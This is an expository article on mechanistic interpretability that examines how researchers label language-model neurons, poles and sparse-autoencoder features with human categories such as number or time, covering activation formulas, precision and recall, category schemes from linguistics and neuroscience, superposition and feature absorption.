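# Sorting the neurons of language models into human-chosen categories: methods, tests and limits

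## What a neuron catalogue is and what it claims

A neuron catalogue is a table that sorts the internal units of a language model into categories that people recognise, such as number, time, space, truth or relation. An entry might read "layer 12, neuron 400: numbers". Researchers build these tables as part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists the field's practical hopes, which include monitoring a model for dangerous reasoning, changing its behaviour and predicting what it will do in untested situations. A catalogue could help with any of these if its entries were true. But an entry as short as "numbers" can be true in one sense and false in another, so it helps to start with what a neuron computes.

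### From a token to an activation

A language model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. For each token, the model keeps a vector called the residual stream, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. In each layer, an attention block adds information from other tokens to this vector, and then an MLP block (multi-layer perceptron, or feed-forward layer) adds the result of a computation on that vector alone. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write the stream after layer $i$ as a running sum, $r^{(i)} = r^{(i-1)} + a^{(i)} + m^{(i)}$, where $a^{(i)}$ is the layer's attention output and $m^{(i)}$ its MLP output. After the last layer, the model converts the sum into next-token probabilities.

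A neuron, in the sense that matters here, is one hidden unit of an MLP block. GPT-2 medium, a small model from 2019, has 98,304 of them. In that older design, which Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, set out, the neuron's activation on a token is

$$a = \sigma(w_{in} \cdot x + b)$$

where $x$ is the normalised residual stream at that token, $w_{in}$ and $b$ are weights that stay the same once training ends, and $\sigma$ is a function (GELU) that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and flattens negative ones to about zero. The block then adds $a \cdot w_{out}$ to the stream. The vector $w_{out}$ is the same on every token; only the amount of it varies. A neuron is thus a simple rule: to the extent that the stream points in this direction, push it in that one.

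A label can therefore describe either the input that makes the neuron fire or the effect of its output. To find the effect, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, 2026) multiply the output vector by the matrix that turns the stream into token scores, then list the tokens that the neuron promotes and suppresses. The input and the effect can involve different tokens. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that lowers the probability of year tokens, meaning every whole-number token between 1700 and 2050. They also observed that such suppressing neurons tend to activate where a token they suppress is plausible but not certain, so this "year neuron" presumably fires on the words before a possible year and may be silent on the year itself.

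Newer models such as Llama, Gemma and OLMo use gated neurons, which have a second input vector. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, give the activation as

$$a = \mathrm{Swish}(w_{gate} \cdot x) \times (w_{in} \cdot x)$$

where Swish is a close cousin of GELU. Suppose the gate product is 3 and the input product is 2. Swish(3) is about 2.86, so the activation is about 5.7. Turn the input product to −2 and the activation becomes −5.7: the neuron now subtracts the same vector that it added before. If the gate product is −3, Swish comes to about −0.14 and the activation stays small whatever the sign of the input.

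A gated neuron's activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and these two sides are its poles. A GELU neuron's activation never falls below about −0.17. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, count each gated neuron as two features, one per sign, because the two poles respond to nearly perpendicular directions in the residual stream. A label such as "number" may therefore fit one pole and be unrelated to the other.

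### What an entry looks like

Arora and colleagues write a pole as L23/N8079−, meaning layer 23, neuron 8079, negative side. They traced which neurons matter when Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta, answers questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" A second catalogue, in *Darkness Visible* (2026), covers seven neurons and gives a firing rate for each. Two lines from each study:

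| Unit | Label | What stands behind the label | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| L23/N8079− | say a capital | automatic description: the word "is" in references to state capitals | Arora and colleagues |
| L19/N4478+ | state | automatic description: statehood | Arora and colleagues |
| N2928 | sequential structure | fires on ordinals, lists and parallel structure; rate 91.4% | *Darkness Visible* |
| N2600 | concrete reference | fires on dollar signs, dates and names; rate 79.2% | *Darkness Visible* |

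The top line mixes the two parts of the rule, because "Say a capital" refers to an effect on the output while the description beside it refers to an input.

For someone else to check these entries, they would also need to state the threshold at which a unit counts as firing and the text on which it was measured. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, count any positive activation as firing, which suits the older neurons but would miss the negative activations of a gated one. Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, points out that a neuron's response to a concept is a spread of values over a population of prompts chosen by a researcher.

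### Mixed neurons and learned features

A polysemantic unit responds to several things that appear unrelated, while a monosemantic unit responds to one coherent thing. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts two examples of polysemantic neurons from ResNet50, an image classifier. Neuron 1929 responded strongly to lipstick and wild boars, and neuron 1506 to clock faces, tall ground-walking birds and combination locks. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) does not treat either term as a formal definition. It can be unclear whether things are related. For example, clock faces and combination locks are both dials with marks around the edge, so they could count as one thing, though it is harder to include the birds.

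A catalogue with a single label column can hide the fact that a neuron responds to several kinds of text. *NeuronScope* (2026) notes that most description methods still give each neuron one fixed description. It shows that the pieces of text that activate neuron 2941 in the fifth layer of Llama 3.1 8B fall into several well-separated groups.

Superposition is a hypothesis about why a single neuron can respond to several concepts. A layer has fewer neurons than there are concepts in the world. If most concepts are rare, a network could store each one as its own combination of neurons and let the combinations overlap. For instance, two neurons can hold three concepts as three directions 120 degrees apart. The directions interfere with one another, but if two of the concepts rarely occur on the same token, their interference rarely does harm. In this arrangement, at least one neuron's value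 depends on more than one concept.

*Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number* explains mixed neurons more simply, by the choice of coordinates. A network with no more concepts than neurons could still store the concepts at an angle to the neurons, and each neuron would then look mixed, so a mixed neuron is not in itself evidence of superposition. The nonlinear function works against this arrangement to some degree, because it acts on each neuron separately and so favours directions that line up with single neurons.

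Researchers use learned features to try to undo the mixing. A sparse autoencoder is a small, separate network trained on the language model's activations. Its encoder turns an activation vector $x$ into a much longer list, $f = g(W_{enc}(x - b_{pre}) + b_{enc})$, where $g$ is again a nonlinear function. Training pushes nearly all entries of the list to zero on any given token. The decoder rebuilds $x$ from the remaining entries, multiplying each by its own direction and adding the results. An entry and its direction together form a learned feature. A transcoder works similarly, but it reproduces the MLP block's output from the block's input.

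A catalogue can list learned features as well as neurons. But the features belong to the second network, whose reconstruction is imperfect, and Sharkey and colleagues add that the features depend on that network's training data.

### A short history

The practice is older than today's language models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces hand inspection of text models to work from 2015 and 2016 that found neurons for quotation marks, brackets, line length and negation. In 2017 David Bau and colleagues introduced network dissection for vision models. They compared the image regions where a unit responded with regions people had marked as showing a concept, and labelled the unit with the concept that overlapped best. In the same year Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI trained a network to predict the next character of Amazon reviews and came across a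 single unit that tracked whether a review was favourable. In 2019 Fahim Dalvi and colleagues automated the search with probes, small classifiers that predict a category from activations. In 2023 Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, probed seven language models for more than 100 features in ten categories, and Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 write a description for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL.

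By then much of the field was already moving away from neurons. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* called uninterpretable neurons "a serious roadblock" and proposed using learned features instead, and by mid-2024 sparse autoencoders worked on models with billions of parameters. In 2026 some researchers returned to neurons, after Arora and colleagues and Shabalin and Piotrowski reported that neurons are a better unit of analysis than most had assumed.

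### Four claims in one label

Someone who writes "this is a number neuron" may mean any of four things:

1. It fires on numbers.
2. It fires on little else.
3. The model uses it to process numbers.
4. It and its fellows account for how the model handles numbers.

Each of these needs its own evidence. It makes sense to test them in the order above, because counting where a neuron fires takes less work than intervening on the model.

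For example, a text of 10,000 tokens might include 300 numbers, and a neuron might fire on 240 of them and on 560 other tokens. Its recall, the share of the category's tokens on which it fires, is 80%. Its precision, the share of its firings that fall in the category, is 30%. That is ten times what chance would give, but most of the neuron's firings are still on tokens that aren't numbers. A list of example tokens would not show this, because the examples would all be numbers.

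Real entries can be more extreme. If N2928 fires on 91.4% of tokens, its precision for any category that makes up a tenth of the text cannot exceed about 11%. The label "Sequential structure" can at best describe where that neuron fires more strongly than usual.

A neuron's firing also doesn't show whether the model uses that neuron. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) reports a test of this on fairly small models. The experimenters picked out neurons selective for "time" phrases such as *yesterday*, and others selective for the "agent", the doer of an action. They then disabled, or ablated, each set and measured what changed. Without the time neurons, the models' score on time phrases fell by 2.4 to 4.9% at every size. Without the agent neurons, the score on agents fell in the two smallest models but rose by 1.9% and 14.4% in the two larger ones, even though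 those neurons were selective for agents. The paper attributes the rise to redundant or interfering representations in the larger models.

A neuron can also fail the first test and still affect the model's answers. L23/N8079− fires on the word "is", which makes it a poor capital-city neuron by that test. Yet on most of 50 questions about state capitals, Arora and colleagues could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state by scaling the neuron's activation to between zero and twice its normal value. They also scaled six groups of neurons on the Dallas question, and this changed the top answer for every group except "state". The label "state" therefore lacks the support that the other five have, but the state neurons may still affect the answer, since the top answer is a coarse measure and other neurons may have the same effect.

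The fourth claim is about a set of neurons and what the set leaves out. Arora and colleagues use two scores for it. Faithfulness is how much of a behaviour survives when every neuron outside the set is held at its average value. Completeness is how much survives when the neurons in the set are held at their averages instead, so lower is better. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 neurons came close to perfect on both scores for making a verb agree with its subject in number. That is strong evidence, but only for grammatical number in four sentence templates. The claim doesn't require any labels, because a neuron enters the set through its effect on the verb and may fire on things nobody would label as number. Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021), in *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, distinguish "focused" neurons, which capture a concept individually, from "group" neurons, which do so only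 in combination. A table that scores neurons one at a time will tend to miss group neurons.

### Categories fixed before and categories formed after

Researchers can arrive at the categories in two ways. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish research that looks for components to fit given roles from research that starts with the components and asks what their roles are. In the first kind, the categories exist before the analysis. The ten categories of *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* are an example. Wilam's inventory is a stricter one because a rule produced it. The rule includes every construct in the grammar of the programming language Python that appears as text of its own, plus every public built-in name. This gives 206 categories, and Wilam built test prompts for 188 of them. Finding no neurons for a category on such a list is itself a result. However, the list cannot reveal a category that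 nobody thought of, which is Feldhus and Kopf's main objection to fixed concept sets.

In a 2024 study of GPT-2, Gurnee and colleagues derived their categories from the neurons instead of choosing them in advance. They compared neurons across five copies of the model that differed only in their random starting weights, and kept the 1,253 of 98,304 that had close counterparts in the other copies. They inspected these by hand and only then sorted them into families. One family responds to a token's position in the text, a category few people would have written down in advance. Families formed this way fit the neurons they came from more or less by construction, so they need to be checked on fresh text before they count as tested.

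Many catalogues fall somewhere in between. When Arora and colleagues traced the Dallas question, they found 257 neurons and hand-picked 23 with meaningful descriptions. The 23 form six groups, which match those that Jack Lindsey and colleagues reported in 2025 for a different model. Arora and colleagues call the match striking. It may well be, but they already knew the earlier groups when they selected only about a tenth of the neurons, so that knowledge may have helped produce the match.

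*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) separates the two steps more. An automatic method first found communities of neurons that particular predictions depend on, and a language model then gave each community one primary label from a human-written list of eight classes. Lexical behaviours, such as completing a stock phrase, made up 42.3% of the communities. Grammar and agreement made up only 2.9% but covered 15.3% of the prompts, so the size of a category depends a good deal on whether one counts its neurons or the text they help predict.

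## Choosing the categories

Researchers must define a category such as "number" before they can sort neurons into it. The word covers digits, quantities, dates and the grammatical difference between *dog* and *dogs*, and a neuron can fit one of these definitions but not another.

Suppose that a neuron fires on 100 tokens in a sample of text. Of these, 62 are years in digits, such as 1848, and 18 are amounts in digits, such as the 300 in "300 sheep". Another 12 are number words that count something, such as "twelve", and the last 8 are names of months. The neuron's precision then depends on the definition:

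| What "number" means | Firings that qualify | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| a token made of digits | years, amounts in digits | 80% |
| a quantity (how many, how much) | amounts in digits, number words | 30% |
| a date or part of one | years, months | 70% |
| a plural word form | none | 0% |

In a catalogue that requires a precision of at least 60%, this neuron belongs under "number" if number means digits, but not if it means quantity. In the second case it belongs under "time" if there is such a category and it includes dates. If the catalogue defines number by digits and time by dates, the neuron fits both categories, and the compilers would have to list it twice or pick one.

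Gurnee and colleagues found a "year neuron" that suppresses the token "1800". That token can be a year or, as in "1800 sheep", an amount, and a list of tokens can't separate the two uses. Anyone building a catalogue therefore has to write down what counts as a member of each category. Existing lists of categories often come with such rules, which is one reason to borrow one.

### Lists from linguistics

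Tag sets are the easiest lists to apply. These are the labels linguists use for parts of speech and grammatical roles, and a program such as spaCy can attach them to millions of words before anyone looks at a neuron. The definition of a member is then independent of the neurons under study. (It still takes a choice to define "number", since spaCy has a tag for numerals, a separate feature for singular and plural, and further labels for dates and for quantities.)

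Researchers can apply the same tags to neurons in the brain. *大脑如何构建句子* (季, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes a *Nature* study that recorded 579 single neurons in eight epilepsy patients during conversation. The researchers used a language-processing model to analyse nearly 2,000 of the patients' sentences, and about 9.2% of the neurons responded to part of speech. Most neurons tracked either sentence structure or word meaning, and very few tracked both. Tag sets mostly describe grammar and word form, so they have few categories for truth or space, which limits their use in a general catalogue.

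An ontology covers meaning better. WordNet, the best-known one for English, arranges word senses in a hierarchy in which, for example, a sapphire is a kind of gem. A researcher can make a category broader or narrower by moving up or down the hierarchy. But WordNet sorts senses, so someone must first decide which sense of "bank" a given token has. It also has no category for a neuron that responds to commas or to a token's position in the text.

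The Natural Semantic Metalanguage is a theory of meaning that the linguist Anna Wierzbicka developed with colleagues. It is based on semantic primes, words too basic to be defined by simpler ones. *A Survey on Semantic Processing Techniques* (2023) counts 64 of them. They include TRUE, WHERE, WHEN, ONE, TWO and MANY, which are close to truth, space, time and number, although "seven" would have to be built from other primes. A definition that uses only primes is called an explication. An explication of sadness might be roughly "something bad happened, I can't do anything about it, because of this I feel something bad." In *Defining emotion concepts* (1992), Wierzbicka argued that such definitions can separate even apparent synonyms such as *sad* and *unhappy*.

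The primes give explanations a place to stop, and *Semantic Primes as Explanans for Emotion in Large Language Models* (2026) uses them for this reason. It argues that researchers can find representations of emotions in most models, but that explaining a model's emotional text by an internal "emotion" is circular. Breaking emotion into dimensions doesn't help much either, because the choice of dimensions tends to be arbitrary and one can always ask for a further explanation of each.

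The paper tests the primes on four instruction-tuned models: Llama-1B, Gemma-2B, Gemma-9B and OLMo-7B. It reports that the primes can be recovered from the models' internals, and that a model treats an explication as interchangeable with the emotion it defines. It also compares the primes with a rival list from psychology, the appraisals, which are judgements of an event, such as whether it is pleasant or under one's control. On the paper's reference model, steering along a direction built from primes controlled emotion about three times as strongly, and twice as selectively, as steering along the best appraisal direction.

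The steering result is the most useful of these because it compares one list of categories with another. Recoverability alone is no reason to prefer the primes, since the paper reports that emotions are recoverable too. But the steering comparison used only one model, and it tested a direction rather than individual neurons, so it doesn't show whether any one neuron stands for GOOD or WANT.

### Groupings from brain science

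Categories can also come from brain science, which groups mental tasks that use the same parts of the brain. *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems* (2026) takes six domains (sensory, spatial, numerical, reasoning, social and abstract) from Neurosynth, a database that pools published brain-imaging results. The numerical domain means calculation and arithmetic, so it would not include a neuron that responds to years or plurals.

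Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of such a grouping on neurons in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*. They assembled 46 tasks in four groups, each corresponding to a known network in the human brain: eight tasks on language, 20 on formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), nine on physical reasoning and nine on social reasoning. They ran these tasks on six open models with 24 to 123 billion parameters.

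Each task consists of paired prompts that differ in one detail and have different answers. For example, "The keys on the table" calls for *are* and "The key on the table" for *is*. Han and colleagues scored each neuron $i$ by

$$\text{attribution}_i = (z_i^{\text{original}} - z_i^{\text{alternative}}) \, \nabla_i \mathcal{L}$$

where the $z$ terms are the neuron's activations on the two prompts and $\nabla_i \mathcal{L}$ is the rate at which the model's preference for the right answer changes with that activation. A neuron scores highly only if it distinguishes *keys* from *key* and this difference also affects the choice of verb. The researchers summed the scores over all pairs in a task and kept the top 0.1% of positively scored neurons, which came to between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons depending on the model.

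For each pair of tasks, they then divided the number of neurons in both sets by the number in either set to measure overlap. The average overlap was 12.9% for tasks in the same group and 3.0% for tasks in different groups. For two sets of 2,000 neurons, that is about 460 and 117 shared neurons, respectively. They also tested the model on one task while giving the top neurons of another task the activations they would have had on the alternative prompt. This lowered accuracy by 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks came from the same group and by 2.5 points when they came from different groups.

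This is good evidence that the four groups correspond to something in the models, but it supports some categories more than others. Five of the eight language tasks depend on the difference between singular and plural, so part of the overlap within "language" may be overlap within grammatical number. Seven of the nine physical tasks share a prompt template. Han and colleagues checked that similar wording doesn't account for the whole pattern, and found that GPT-2, which performs no better than chance on the reasoning tasks, separates only language from the rest. For social reasoning, the difference in the intervention test was in the same direction but was not statistically significant.

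The borrowed part of the design also has gaps. Han and colleagues note that many of the 46 tasks have never been tested on human brains, so the assignment of those tasks to a network is a hypothesis. When they had an algorithm group the tasks by neuron overlap alone, its groups matched theirs well (0.78 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance). But they told the algorithm to make four groups, so the result is better evidence for which tasks belong together than for how many groups there are.

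A category can also come directly from brain recordings, by picking the parts of a model whose activity resembles a person's. This looks riskier, because the model may not need those parts for the task. ETV Bharat's *AI 'Brain' May Look Like Our Own* (2026) reports on a study of 17 models and of people who solved the same pattern puzzles while wearing EEG caps. The researchers looked at attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. The models could still solve the puzzles after the researchers switched off the heads most similar to the brain signals, but performance collapsed when they switched off a different set, the function vector heads. Han and colleagues avoid this problem because they borrowed only the grouping of tasks and chose the neurons by their effect on the model's answers.

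### How fine, how exclusive, and what is left over

Researchers who write their own list of categories can fit it exactly to their question, but they must also set every rule for using it. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography*, defined five classes for the features learned by sparse autoencoders. They trained the autoencoders on every fourth layer of GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.1 8B, with 16,384 features per layer in the first model and 32,768 in the second. For each feature, they gave GPT-4 the 20 tokens that activated it most, each with five tokens of context, and asked it to write a short description and choose exactly one class.

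| Class | Rule | Example from layer 24 of GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|
| semantic | tokens share a property of meaning | *dog*, *house*, *car* |
| syntactic | tokens share a grammatical role | *who*, *that*, *which* as relative pronouns |
| lexical | tokens share a surface form | endings such as *-ment* and *-ness* |
| prediction | activation correlates above 0.5 with the model's uncertainty about the next token | openings such as "For example" |
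| other | no consistent pattern | |

The first decision in making such a list is how fine the classes should be. The class "semantic" covers almost everything that a catalogue of number, time, space and truth is meant to separate, so Guo and colleagues split it into five subclasses: concreteness, event structure, affect, social or mental content, and spatial content. They took these subclasses from three earlier research programmes on the brain, along with predictions about where in the brain each should matter, and counted a prediction only if at least two of the programmes supported it. They then measured how well the features predicted brain activity in eight people who listened to stories, and the results followed the predicted pattern with a rank correlation of 0.72.

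Guo and colleagues repeated this with two other lists. Seven groups made from a published set of 65 attributes of experience gave 0.61, and four groups based on the properties people name when they describe things gave 0.54. The result held with both lists, though its size depended on the list. None of the three lists has a separate group for quantity, so a feature for prices doesn't clearly fit any of their groups.

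*Cognitive Expert Language Models* offers a more general rule, which is to divide categories only as finely as the evidence can distinguish. It uses six domains because fewer would have merged systems that brain imaging can separate, such as spatial navigation and early sensory processing, and more would have required distinctions too fine for the brain maps to support. A neuron catalogue following this rule would split "number" into digits and quantities only if the test text had enough examples of each to measure precision and recall separately.

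The second decision is whether a unit may belong to several classes. In their main analysis, Guo and colleagues assign each feature to only one class (hard assignment), which they list as a limitation. One feature, for example, responds to *never*, *suddenly*, *rarely* and *unexpectedly*, and falls between the semantic and prediction classes. To see whether such cases mattered, they ran a soft version in which GPT-4 gave each class a confidence between 0 and 1. They then compared how much of the variation in brain activity was explained by each class and no other. For semantic features this was 0.048 with hard assignment and 0.045 with soft, for syntactic features 0.011 and 0.012, and for prediction features 0.006 and 0.007.

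These totals barely moved, but they are sums over thousands of features and are weak evidence about any single entry. In layer 24, GPT-4's highest confidence was above 0.8 for only 78% of the features. For the remaining 22%, a table that prints only one class leaves out the labelling model's uncertainty. That may not matter in a study of averages, but there is more reason to keep the soft scores in a catalogue whose users look up individual neurons.

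Other researchers allow overlap differently. Han and colleagues classify a neuron as shared if it ranks highly in two or more groups. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) describes the company Goodfire's neuron atlas, which divides a neuron's behaviour into modes and distinguishes neurons with one mode, mostly one, or several. One example is a neuron for Colorado with a rare second mode for tornadoes. A catalogue with one row per mode could file the Colorado mode under places and the tornado mode under weather, without assigning the whole neuron to either.

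Designers of a scheme also have to decide whether to include a class for leftovers. Guo and colleagues' "other" class held 8% of features in layer 24 but 23% in layer 44, near the end of the model, which shows where their scheme fits least well. Human annotators agreed with only 62% of GPT-4's "other" labels, so the class is an imprecise measure of what is uninterpretable. But a catalogue without one has to assign every unit to some other category, even when none fits, which can produce entries with no basis.

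The last decision is what counts as a member of each category, and it can change a catalogue even if the categories stay the same. Guo and colleagues' prediction class depends on a cutoff of 0.5, which could reasonably have been different. When they lowered it to 0.3, prediction features rose from 18% to 24% of layer 24 and semantic features fell from 41% to 37%. At 0.7, the shares were 11% and 44%.

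Whether a neuron belongs to a category can also depend on which tokens are scored. Han and colleagues computed their scores only at the last token of the prompt, just before the answer. This method gives no score for number agreement to a neuron that fires on the word "keys" and is silent afterwards, even if later neurons use what it added to the residual stream. A catalogue based on where neurons fire might list the same neuron as a clear example of a plural neuron.

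### Neurons first, categories afterwards

In 2024, Gurnee and colleagues first selected neurons that recur across retrained copies of a model, and only then looked for categories. They reasoned that a neuron found in every copy is more likely to respond to one coherent thing.

They ran 100 million tokens through the copies and correlated the activations of each neuron in the first copy with those of every neuron in the others. The best match in each copy shows how closely the neuron recurs there. Some correlation would arise anyway, however, since with thousands of candidates one of them will fit fairly well by luck. They therefore repeated the search with random mixtures of the other copy's neurons and subtracted the result:

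$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{|M|} \sum_{m \in M} \left( \max_{j} \rho_{i,j}^{m} - \max_{j} \bar{\rho}_{i,j}^{m} \right)$$

Here $M$ is the set of other copies, $\rho$ is the correlation with a real neuron and $\bar{\rho}$ is the correlation with a random mixture. They called a neuron universal if this excess was above 0.5, though they say there is no principled way to choose the threshold. By this standard, 1.23% of neurons were universal in GPT-2 medium, 1.26% in Pythia-160M and 4.16% in GPT-2 small.

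The universal neurons were usually inactive and occasionally very active, as one would expect of neurons that respond to one specific thing, while the input to other neurons was spread in roughly a bell curve. Gurnee and colleagues wrote several hundred automatic tests to sort the universal neurons into families. Some neurons respond to a single letter and to tokens that begin with it. One fires almost exactly when the previous token contains a comma, and another fires in medical text. A few have effects with no everyday name, such as raising or lowering the model's overall uncertainty about the next token.

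This order of work prevents researchers from favouring neurons that suit a list of categories, because the list doesn't exist yet. Human categories still entered at the second step. The tests checked properties such as whether a token is in capitals or contains a digit, along with spaCy's tags, so a neuron with a pattern outside these would be hard to place. The families also cover only a small and probably unrepresentative part of each model. In GPT-2 medium, almost 99% of neurons failed the universality threshold, and those may be harder to name than the ones that passed. Because the copies shared a design and training data, recurrence among them doesn't show that a differently trained model would have the same families.

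### Whether a model's categories are ours

All of these methods end with a human label, which assumes that the unit's grouping is close enough to a human one for the label to fit. Michael Pichat and colleagues dispute this in a series of papers that treat neurons as a subject for cognitive psychology. They argue that a model's neurons divide language into their own categories, which need not match human concepts. The neuron for Colorado and tornadoes could be an example. A person would be unlikely to group the two, but the words have similar endings, and a network that processes pieces of words might group them for that reason.

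A more general doubt comes from holism, the philosophical view that words get their meaning from their relations to other words. In *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, Grindrod (2026) explains why language models seem to fit this view. Word2vec, an early and much smaller kind of network, gives each word a position in a space where words with similar meanings lie close together. The axes of this space have no readable meaning. Two such spaces can represent the same meanings with different axes, or even different numbers of axes, as long as each word has the same nearest neighbours in both. Grindrod holds that the same is true of current models, which adjust each word's position to its context.

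On the holist view, the representation of "seven" does not need an ingredient called "number", as long as it lies near those of "six" and "eight". Learned features seem to count against this view because they suggest that meanings are built from parts. For example, "king" might be a combination of masculine, royal and leader. Grindrod concludes that holism still holds, provided that the features are countable.

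Holism about meaning would affect how we interpret a catalogue of neurons more than whether we can build one. A neuron that fires on "seven" and all related number words, but on few other words, would have high precision and recall for the number category whichever theory of meaning is right. A holist would object only to calling that neuron a component of the meaning of "seven".

A brain-imaging study also suggests that models organise the meanings of some sentences differently from people. *Human brains track who did what to whom* (Dolan, 2026) reports on the study, which looked at sentences that contain the same words in a different order, such as "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog". The finding is most relevant to categories of relation, where word order determines who did what.

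The main reply is that models learn from human text. Predicting the next word requires many of the distinctions that people make, such as singular and plural or past and future, so training favors representing them. The clustering by Han and colleagues supports this for broad groups of tasks, since the algorithm used only the neuron overlaps. It also shows that the match isn't automatic, because GPT-2 also learned from human text but lacked the finer division.

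It is less clear whether the match extends to narrow categories. Guo and colleagues' classes left out only 8% of features in layer 24, but this is weak evidence that people can name nearly everything in the layer, because a class as broad as "semantic" covers most features whose tokens have anything in common. They put one of their ambiguous features, which responds to *old*, *ancient*, *ran*, *dark* and *cold*, in the semantic class. It would probably have matched nothing in a list of narrow categories, each with its own rule for membership.

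## Choosing what to label: neurons, poles or learned features

After choosing the categories, whoever compiles a catalogue has to decide whether each row stands for a neuron, a pole or a learned feature. A layer with 512 gated neurons gives 512 rows if each row is a neuron and 1,024 if each is a pole. If each row is a learned feature, the person who trains the sparse autoencoder chooses the number, which could be 512 or 100,000.

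Neurons and poles are parts of the model itself, so anyone with the weights can compute the same activation for layer 12, neuron 400, without training anything. In gated models, poles are better units to label than whole neurons, because one label may not fit both poles. Learned features require extra training and describe the model only approximately, but each one may respond to a single thing where a neuron responds to several. How much this helps depends on how many different things neurons respond to, which researchers disagree about more now than they did in 2023.

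### Why researchers turned to learned features

In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic made an influential case against labelling neurons. They trained a one-layer language model with 512 MLP neurons. One neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to fetch a web page) and Korean text. These are hard to fit into one category.

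They had hoped to prevent such mixing by training models in which very few neurons are active at once, which removes superposition. The neurons stayed mixed, and they explain why with a model small enough to work out by hand. It has one neuron, which is either on or off, and four equally common situations, A, B, C and D, each followed by its own token. Training minimises the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. If the neuron fires only in A, the model gets A right with certainty and has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time. If it fires in both A and B, the model always guesses between two. The average losses are

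$$\tfrac{1}{4} \cdot 0 + \tfrac{3}{4} \ln 3 \approx 0.82 \quad \text{for A only,} \qquad \ln 2 \approx 0.69 \quad \text{for A and B.}$$

Training therefore favours the mixed neuron, even if A and B are unrelated. This isn't superposition, because a single neuron can't form overlapping combinations. So neurons could still be mixed even if the superposition hypothesis is wrong. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes other ways neurons can be mixed without superposition, including features that sit at an angle to the neurons, features that are not straight directions, and compositional representations that contain no features.

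Bricken and colleagues used sparse autoencoders instead. They trained each autoencoder to minimise the squared error of its reconstruction plus a penalty proportional to the sum of its features' non-negative activations. The penalty keeps most features at zero. They trained dictionaries (sets of learned features) of between 512 and 131,072 features on 8 billion activation vectors, and examined one of 4,096 features closely.

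They wanted a dictionary to meet three conditions: people can say when each feature is active, people can say what it does to later computation, and the features together explain a significant part of what the layer does. They judged the typical feature interpretable. They took no position on whether a model is really made of such features or the features are only a convenient description after the fact.

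### How learned features break up a category

A catalogue needs its rows to correspond to its categories. Larger dictionaries make this harder because one broad feature in a small dictionary can split into several narrow ones in a larger dictionary.

Suppose a text contains 300 numbers and a small dictionary has one number feature, which fires on 240 of them, a recall of 80%. In a larger dictionary, the same 240 tokens might be split equally among eight features, for years, prices, sports scores and so on. Together the eight still cover 80% of the numbers, but each has a recall of only 10%. A catalogue that lists only features with a recall of at least 50% would then contain no number features. A count of a model's number features is also meaningful only if the dictionary's size is given.

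Scoring groups of features together can deal with splitting. Absorption, which David Chanin and colleagues named in *A is for Absorption* (2024), is harder to notice. A feature that seems to represent a general category does not activate on some members of that category, because a more specific feature activates instead.

The penalty on activations explains this. Suppose that "number" and "1984" are perpendicular directions of length 1, and that the token "1984" contains both at strength 1. An autoencoder with one feature for each direction incurs a penalty of 2 on this token. But if the "1984" feature points halfway between the two directions, it can rebuild the same vector on its own at a strength of $\sqrt{2}$, which lowers the penalty by 29%. Training therefore tends towards a "number" feature that fires on most numbers but not on 1984.

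If 90 of the 300 numbers in the text are common enough to have absorbing features of their own, the general feature fires on at most 210. As a number detector, it would miss some of the most common numbers and its recall couldn't exceed 70%, though its precision could still be perfect. Reading its strongest examples wouldn't reveal the gap, because the missed numbers never appear among them.

Arora and colleagues argue that splitting and absorption make learned features polysemantic too, which brings back some of the problem the features were meant to solve. They add that an autoencoder leaves an error term, the part of the activation it fails to rebuild, which nobody can interpret. *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a wider disappointment in 2024 and 2025. Teams that mapped the same model got different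 results, and a feature that researchers had taken to mean "God" might activate on any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or on text with no logical connection to God. The post is a commentator's summary and gives no error rates, but differing maps are a serious problem for a catalogue because two people could follow the same rules and produce different tables.

### Neurons as a basis for circuits

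Arora and colleagues found that the way earlier work compared learned features with neurons largely explains why researchers seemed to need far fewer features to account for a behaviour. This had seemed to be the one clear advantage of learned features, despite their faults.

Earlier studies compared features with the entries of the MLP block's output vector, which is added to the residual stream. Each entry sums contributions from all the layer's neurons. Arora and colleagues instead used the neurons' activations, before the block combines them, because the nonlinear function favours lining up concepts with single neurons but not with single entries of the output vector.

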